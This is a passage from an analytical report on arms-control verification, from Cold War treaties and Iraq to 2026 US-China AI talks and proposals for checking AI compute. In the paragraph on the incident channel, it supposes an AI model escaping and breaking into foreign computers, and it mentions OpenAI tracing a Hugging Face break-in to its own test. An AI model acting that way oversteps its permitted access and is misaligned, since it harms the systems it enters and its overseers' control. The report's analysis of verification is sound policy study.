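The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is the most A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that A finds out about cheating and withdraws the offer.

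As an invented example, suppose the dispute is worth 10 in total. A war would leave A with 7 and B with 2, so avoiding it saves 1. With the new weapons, B could get 8, which is 6 more than it would get if A caught it. If λ and k are both 0.1 and δ is 0.9, A needs at least a 43 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme in each period. If A's spies and satellites can provide that chance, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors.

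If they can manage only 20 per cent, B has to open itself to inspection. What A learns may then improve its prospects in a war at B's expense. The table shows how much detection the deal needs and how much it can survive:

| What A gains in a war from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to stop B from cheating | Most detection the deal can survive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 100% | Deal possible |
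| 0.1 | 46% | 71% | Deal possible |
| 0.3 | 55% | 37% | No deal |

In the last row, inspections thorough enough to deter B from arming would make attacking so attractive to A that no terms could satisfy both sides. B would do better to refuse inspections and start arming.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections reveal only whether B is arming, a deal is always possible, however much B would gain from the weapons (first row). But they assume that a programme has only a small chance of succeeding in any one period. In the example, even perfect and harmless inspections fail once that chance exceeds about 19 per cent, because B could too often finish before A responded. States that expected a sudden breakthrough in AI would be closer to that case than states building missiles, which takes years.

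### What inspectors need to see, and what else they would learn

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 capped the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships but did not provide for inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long.

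After the First World War, limits on aircraft or armies would have required inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. The victors had shown in Germany that inspections could work. Britain refused them at home because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it was hiding weakness, not violations. Inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had. The Admiralty said some stocks were at a "dangerously low level", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States was also hiding weakness, as it worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

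Later research on 24 weapons technologies traces such differences to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much inspectors need to see. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines what else inspectors would learn during an inspection.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
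|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits that states check from outside or with restricted inspections: warships, artillery |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Intrusive inspections often acceptable: nuclear fuel production | Almost no working agreements: cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, spacecraft since 1970 |

States can accept inspection more easily when a technology has few uses, because inspectors then learn little about the rest of the military. Nuclear energy is an example. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and nobody can tell from outside which it is doing. Yet most states have accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.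 West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Spacecraft became harder to limit by agreement as they became more useful. In the 1960s, American intelligence could easily tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to destroy it, and armies and companies had come to depend widely on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban and that the disclosures needed to attempt verification might create an unacceptable risk.

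The same research concludes that military AI will be as hard to control as anything in the table's last cell, because AI's uses are hard to tell apart and nearly universal. It recommends agreements about what states do with AI instead of what they possess. The conclusion about control goes beyond the evidence, because the 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles that carry them. They exclude microprocessors, communications and other technologies that only help weapons work, and much of what AI does is this kind of support. An agreement could also limit the chips and data centres that AI needs, which inspectors may find easier to count than software.

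### What the superpowers counted

From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, made a series of agreements that relied on increasingly close inspection:

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | How it limited intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes | Satellites | No inspectors |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which both sides destroyed | Satellites, data and inspections | Permanent monitoring of only one factory on each side, and an end to inspections after 13 years |
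| START I (1991) | Long-range launchers and the warheads assigned to them | The same methods, plus data from missile tests | Covers over the warheads |
| New START (2010) | Launchers and the warheads actually deployed | Satellites, data and up to 18 inspections a year | Covers over the warheads |

SALT I, the first of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements, succeeded where a similar proposal had failed eight years earlier. In 1964, the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately doubted they could accept such inspections either, because Soviet visitors might learn how American warheads were designed to get past defences. Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I's success to satellites, which had become good enough for the United States to stop asking for inspections.

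The satellites also determined what the agreement could limit. They could photograph a silo but not the missile inside it, so SALT I counted launchers, while the 1964 proposal had focused on missiles. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew although the number of launchers did not. Kaplan makes a similar objection to a limit on pretraining loss, arguing that companies would put their effort into whatever the limit left out.

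Satellites changed between the two negotiations, and Soviet missiles also became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962, American intelligence had trouble telling them apart because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971, the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and used well-known launch pads. The 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave it a reason to refuse even if verification had been easy. Comparing just these two negotiations cannot show which change mattered most.

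Historians also stress what governments wanted from arms control. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used it partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains which agreements states could check better than it explains which ones they wanted.

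### How the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors

Satellites could not verify compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, because the missiles it banned were small and travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the early 1980s, the United States therefore proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet leaders refused because they expected the inspectors to study the strengths and weaknesses of all Soviet weapons.

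As agreement came closer, American officials realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They might learn about stealth aircraft and advanced radar, or demand to see factories that had nothing to do with missiles. Officials called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States had sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look worse. A call for openness is therefore weak evidence that the caller would accept openness itself when it expects the other side to refuse.

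The negotiators solved the hardest problem by limiting what inspectors could see. One Soviet factory had made the banned SS-20 missile and would keep making the permitted SS-25. The missiles had the same first stage but different second stages, and each left the factory in a sealed canister. American inspectors at the gate used an X-ray device that measured the second stage without revealing the rest of the missile. Soviet officials remained wary and later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

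The United States accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations under this system. It needed only to detect cheating often enough to deter it. Banning the whole class of missiles also helped, because one sighting of such a missile after the destruction deadline would prove a violation, whereas a limit of 100 missiles would have required inspectors to count them all. But Coe and Vaynman note that a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none.

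Soviet leaders had meanwhile changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a meeting of the ruling Politburo in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, warned that foreign inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the old resistance to inspections had been mainly an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspections could embarrass the generals without helping the United States win a war, and could give Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, more control over his military. By 1987, his negotiators were proposing to let inspectors inside the missile factories, which went further than the United States wanted.

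Coe and Vaynman describe this as a change in how severe the two sides thought the trade-off was. The new device made inspections safer, but Gorbachev also wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race, which may have made him more willing to believe that inspectors were harmless. It is hard to separate how dangerous leaders thought an inspection would be from how much they wanted the agreement. Still, the episode suggests that outsiders should ask whom secrecy protects.

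### Checking a few missiles instead of all of them

The START treaties limited long-range weapons without banning them, so each side had to verify how many the other had. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organization. The two countries regularly exchanged data on their forces and notified each other of changes.

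The data made a small number of inspections more useful. An American team could arrive at a Russian base at short notice, choose one missile and compare its warhead count with the number Russia had declared. The Russians covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and twenty checks about an 88 per cent chance. Inspectors would not have to see the whole force, as long as Russia could not remove the extra warheads from the chosen missile before they reached it.

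Diplomats and officers had settled even small matters in advance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the rules allowed inspectors to bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". A joint commission handled disputes. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, said that both countries had grown used to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side".

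### Why germs are harder to inspect than chemicals

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From 1995, member states negotiated a protocol to add declarations of important laboratories and factories, routine visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations.

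In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed because they required consensus. American officials said that the protocol would not help them catch violators and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. Other governments also had objections, including Iran and China, which disputed how the draft dealt with export controls.

Both American complaints could be true at once. A vaccine factory grows microbes in tanks that could also grow anthrax, and its staff could clean the tanks before a visit. Inspectors would need wide and frequent access to be confident that no one was cheating. Drug companies feared that inspectors with that access would learn which strains they used and how they grew them, and that an unfounded suspicion would damage their reputations. In the terms of the earlier table, the minimum level of detection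 needed to deter cheating was higher than the maximum that companies and governments would allow.

The American government also wanted to protect its own biodefence programme. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, this was the main reason it passed up a chance for regular inspections of Russian laboratories after the discovery of the Soviet programme. In September 2001, weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment. Officials described both as defensive research. An inspector who found these projects might not have been able to tell whether they were defensive, and a rival could have learned from them which attacks the United States had prepared for.

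Governments accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. Like microbes, chemicals have many civilian uses, but an army needs tonnes of them and shells to carry them, and both are easier to find than a vial of microbes. Few military units handle chemical weapons, so inspectors learn little about the rest of an army. Most of the sensitive information belongs to companies, and the chemical industry helped write rules that protected it. For example, during a surprise inspection, the host can cover equipment and lock away papers unrelated to the treaty.

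The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out, which gives companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join. Barrett and Dannenberg praise similar trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

The American government also had doubts about opening chemical plants and bases to inspection. In 1984, the Defense Department's civilian leaders supported unimpeded inspections of every military or government-owned site. The State Department, the intelligence agencies and the military chiefs objected that the Soviet Union could then enter unrelated secret facilities just by filing a complaint. They did not want to propose anything that the United States itself could not accept.

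Inspectors have since confirmed that member states destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. They have been less successful with weapons that states hid. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and United Nations investigators later found that its forces had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. No state has ever requested one of the surprise inspections, which are the most intrusive part of the treaty.

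### Iraq: disarmed but unable to show it

Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons after losing the Gulf War in 1991. It destroyed many of them secretly that year and kept poor records, which made its later claims to have destroyed them hard to prove. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes, although it planned to resume them once other countries lifted their sanctions. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

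Coe and Vaynman, drawing on the work of the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors largely to protect his own life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. The agency that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also slept there. Iraq obstructed visits mostly at sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

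A more familiar explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was still armed, which fits Baliga and Sjöström's model of deliberate ambiguity. Coe and Vaynman cite Koblentz's finding that no evidence supports this explanation. That seems too strong, because Saddam told an FBI interviewer after his capture that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. He may have had reasons to mislead the interviewer. The two motives are also compatible, since inspections could have exposed him to both plotters at home and enemies abroad.

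American officials treated the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had deceived them before, concealing most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, so they saw even a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Suppose that a regime with hidden weapons would obstruct 90 per cent of visits to a palace, and a disarmed regime that feared a coup would obstruct 80 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the chance of hidden weapons to only 53 per cent after an obstruction. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be protecting its leader, but senior officials gave this explanation little weight.

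The misunderstanding harmed everyone involved. Iraqis endured years of sanctions, several bombing campaigns and then a war that killed well over 100,000 people. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes estimated that the war cost the United States $3 trillion. Permanently inspecting every suspicious site would have cost far less.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq could have accepted such inspections and avoided the war, but this is less certain than they suggest. Inspectors returned in November 2002, after four years away, and carried out more than 700 inspections, some at palaces. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no active nuclear, biological or chemical weapons programme. The United States invaded anyway. The inspections may have come too late to overcome a decade of suspicion, or the American government may have wanted to remove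 Saddam whatever they found. In that second case, Iraq was like the unarmed state in Baliga and Sjöström's model, which cannot safely accept inspection without a guarantee against attack.

### Giving secrets to an intermediary

A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off by learning everything and telling the other side only whether the state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq damaged that trust, and a later inspectorate would have to convince governments that its staff worked for no one else.

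Intermediaries can also help states that have caught someone cheating. Such states face what the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call a "disclosure dilemma". If a government publishes a satellite photograph or an intercepted message, the cheat may learn how the government obtained it and hide better next time. Citing Carnegie and Carson's work, Coe and Vaynman note that public evidence of one state's cheating can also weaken other states' reasons to comply.

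Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organization can help if it can receive intelligence, check it and act on it without spreading it widely. They studied what governments told the IAEA and found that governments shared more after the agency became better at protecting secrets. The number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell, though other changes may have contributed, including the end of the Cold War and stronger inspection powers after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme.

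North Korea's case shows how sharing intelligence with inspectors works and where it can fail. The country told the IAEA that it had separated only a small amount of plutonium, but the agency's samples suggested that it had separated more. In February 1993, the agency showed its governing board American satellite images of two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste, and then demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had used one country's secret intelligence to support an international demand for inspection, but it had no power to enforce that demand.

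The arrangement also gives influence to the countries with the best intelligence, because they choose which secrets to share. A government could report its rivals' violations and keep quiet about its friends'. An agency can reduce this risk by collecting its own evidence, as the IAEA did with its samples. In Ding's model, a confidential channel protects a laboratory that reports a danger in its own work, while Carnegie and Carson's intermediary protects someone who reports on a rival. An AI agency that received both kinds of report would therefore need different safeguards for each.

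### The end of New START

Verification under New START broke down well before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. On 28 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally gave notice that it would stop exchanging data and accepting inspections. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Vladimir Putin said Russia would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks. The United States responded by withholding its own data.

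Russia still promised to stay within the treaty's central limits, and seems to have mostly done so. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials found no large-scale activity above the limits, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. They relied on satellites and other intelligence, which can reveal a large expansion but leave small violations in doubt because a satellite cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

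The trade-off does not explain this breakdown well. Both countries had accepted each other's inspectors for years, and the inspections had not become a greater risk to their secrets. Russia stopped cooperating because of an unrelated war. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements are impossible when one side wants to preserve the existing order and the other wants to overturn it. The earlier treaties contradict this claim as stated, since the United States and the Soviet Union also had opposing aims. But safe inspections are evidently not enough to sustain a treaty if one party wants to use its cooperation as leverage.

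In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded like "a good idea" but apparently did not formally answer it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Its provisions for 18 inspections a year and twice-yearly data exchanges also lapsed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, although both had stopped years earlier.

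No new exchange had replaced them by December 2026. On the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that negotiators were discussing whether to keep observing the limits. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had not taken up Moscow's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the Russian newspaper that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

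Without data, each side has more reason to plan for the worst. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the deployed US and Russian arsenals could both nearly double if every missile and bomber were loaded to capacity, though it considers this highly unlikely. The United States could add perhaps 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines within months, and Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. Neither would need to build new missiles, so a rival watching factories by satellite might see little change.

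One proposal is to replace inspectors with "cooperative technical means", in which countries use government or commercial satellites to count launchers and track bombers. This would reveal less than an inspection and suit governments that no longer want each other's officers on their bases. It would work better for launchers, which SALT I counted, than for warheads, which New START also counted.

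Including China would make agreement harder. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An equal limit would either let China expand its arsenal several times over or require the other two to make deep cuts. Openness might also be riskier for China, because a state with a small arsenal depends more on hiding it. An enemy that knew where every weapon was might hope to destroy them all.

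On 19 November 2026, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Trump said that China had asked whether the United States would cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons if China stopped building more, and called this "a hard thing". But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate.

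## Diplomacy on AI and proposals for verifying agreements

Governments have agreed many times to talk about the dangers of advanced AI, but as of early December 2026, no agreement between states limited how fast any of them could develop it or gave one state the right to inspect another's data centres.

### Declarations and one treaty

A series of international AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration signed there recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

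| Text | Who joined | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Cooperation on identifying risks |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | Open to European and other states | Binding rules on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
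| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | General principles |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary cooperation |

Only the Council of Europe convention binds the states that ratify it. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so it would not restrain a military race. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

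### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which is a reason for Washington to attend but also a reason for Beijing to say little.

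China's commerce ministry announced in September that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own account of what they had agreed, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts match closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, wherever China's State Council wrote "AI". Both announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

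Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

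The channel could still help in an emergency. If an American company's model escaped and broke into Chinese computers, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. But a government can warn only about what it knows, and OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own test. A warning would also reveal the sender's progress, as in Ding's model.

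US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Testing methods are among the safer things to share because they help a rival find dangers without showing it how to build a better model.

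Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others only of "major" actions or operations.

The Chinese account mentions no such agreement. In the state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Bessent's statement is evidence that the leaders discussed the subject, but without a joint text it is weak evidence of what either promised.

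A promise to keep humans involved would be very hard to check, since a software update could remove the human from a weapon without changing how it looks from outside. States might keep the promise anyway, because none wants a machine to start a war by mistake. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

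### Washington's changing tone

Trump became somewhat more willing to discuss AI risk in autumn 2026, but not to accept international rules. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). But in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

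His administration was also tightening controls on chips. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because China was building its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. The controls may lengthen the American lead, which Amodei saw as the time available for a slowdown. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to count because no foreign company sold them.

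### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

Many governments had wanted more. A month earlier, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed negotiating a "draft protocol" by 2028, and a group of seven countries had wanted one in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

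The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few could block the majority. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. The Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Agreeing to draft a text goes further than promising to talk, but any two-year draft can still end as a voluntary framework, which the states most able to build such weapons have the most reason to prefer.

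### Ways to check an agreement on AI development

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a moratorium could fail for lack of verification even if it were in every state's interest. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Most verification proposals therefore start with the specialized chips that train and run AI models, which inspectors can count.

The most detailed assessment is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues. It concludes that states could eventually check large-scale AI development through six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. The table combines these layers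 with the more basic step of counting chips. Its judgements of readiness are approximate.

| Method | What it could detect | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and data centres | Chips missing from the accounts | A state's total computing power and where it is | Usable now for new chips, less so for old ones |
| Inspection of declared sites | Extra chips or forbidden wiring | Suppliers, layout and weak points | Usable once states agree on access |
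| Measurements on hardware | Training at a site that claims only to serve customers | Patterns of work, or the model itself if devices record too much | Parts exist, but not a system that rival states trust |
| Confidential proof of a training run | False claims about a declared run | Little, if the checking computer is secure | Research on small models |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and orders to cheat | Methods that staff know | Usable now, but weak where governments punish informers |
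| National intelligence | Large undeclared sites and secret plans | Whatever spies can find | In use |

Verification would begin with a state declaring its chips and their locations. Because a few companies make most of the advanced chips, inspectors could compare the declaration with sales records. Past sales are harder to trace. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. With that much uncertainty, inspectors could not build a reliable starting inventory from the records.

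Inspectors at a declared site could match serial numbers and check the cables. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions needs much smaller groups. Kulp and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describe chips that work at full speed only within a small fixed set. A data centre using such chips could serve customers but would be poorly suited to training a large model.

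Between visits, one device could record traffic between chips and another their power use, which tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm during training. To protect secrets, the traffic recorder could keep only a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. Chips could also sign records of their own work, and some already have security features designed for this. But Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *TEE.fail*, extracted the secret keys from leading processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and could then forge such records, including for Nvidia's AI chips. Their attack requires physical access to the machine, which the state under inspection would have every day.

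A developer could also prove what happened in a training run without publishing the model. It would save copies of the model at regular intervals and give inspectors hashes of these copies, the data and the code. Inspectors would later rerun the training for a few randomly chosen intervals on a secure computer. If the developer had told the truth, each rerun would start from one saved copy and produce something very close to the next. The match is rarely exact because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so inspectors have to allow some error, and a cheat can try to hide within it. Researchers have defeated several early versions of the method.

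A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a claim is true while revealing nothing else, would avoid the need for a shared computer. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters took 15 minutes, and checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. Leading models are at least thousands of times larger and train for many thousands of steps, so the technique is far from practical for them.

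All these proofs concern runs that a developer has declared. To find a secret one, a state would rely more on informers and spies. If 100 employees knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63 per cent. With 20 employees it would be 18 per cent. If AI agents took over research, fewer people would need to know about a violation, which could make cheating easier to hide. Informers also take great risks. Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

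### When models need fewer chips

Counting chips works best if a dangerous model needs a great many of them. Suppose that it takes 10^26 operations to reach some dangerous capability today, and that better methods cut this sixfold every year. A leading AI chip of 2023, Nvidia's H100, might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A 100-day training run would then need:

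| Years from now | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |

A satellite could probably find the first site, but the last would fit in a few rooms of an ordinary building. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models already needed fewer operations than the number in the first row.

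*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At the speeds above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Monitoring such small clusters would bring many universities and small companies under inspection. The limits might also have to keep falling as training methods became more efficient, so the treaty would restrict research into such methods. Inspectors could not detect this research by counting chips and would have to rely on interviews, informers and intelligence.

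Progress after pretraining is difficult to verify for different reasons. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at problems, which is a lot like answering customers, so the two might be hard to tell apart with a power meter. The attempts can also come from chips in different places, so limits on wiring would do less to prevent this kind of training. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning on computers scattered around the world to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters.

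Inspectors could respond by checking ordinary use as well. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's output with what a trusted copy would have produced from the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to save computing power. Inspectors could use a test like this to confirm that chips were running the declared model, but it would not show whether the developer later used the answers for training. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for training after pretraining, which a cluster of 16 H100s could reach in about six months.

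These problems weaken a limit on single training runs more than a limit on a country's total computing power. A developer trying to overtake the leading models needs chips for experiments and failed attempts as well as for the final run. Verification may therefore catch a large national programme, but a small group reproducing last year's dangerous model could escape detection.

### Sabotage instead of agreement

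States might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. A rival could begin with spying and covert tampering, then attack the power supply of a data centre, and finally bomb the data centre itself. If every state expected this, none would expect to gain from seeking dominance.

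The threat has one advantage over a treaty, because no one has to accept inspectors or trust a promise.

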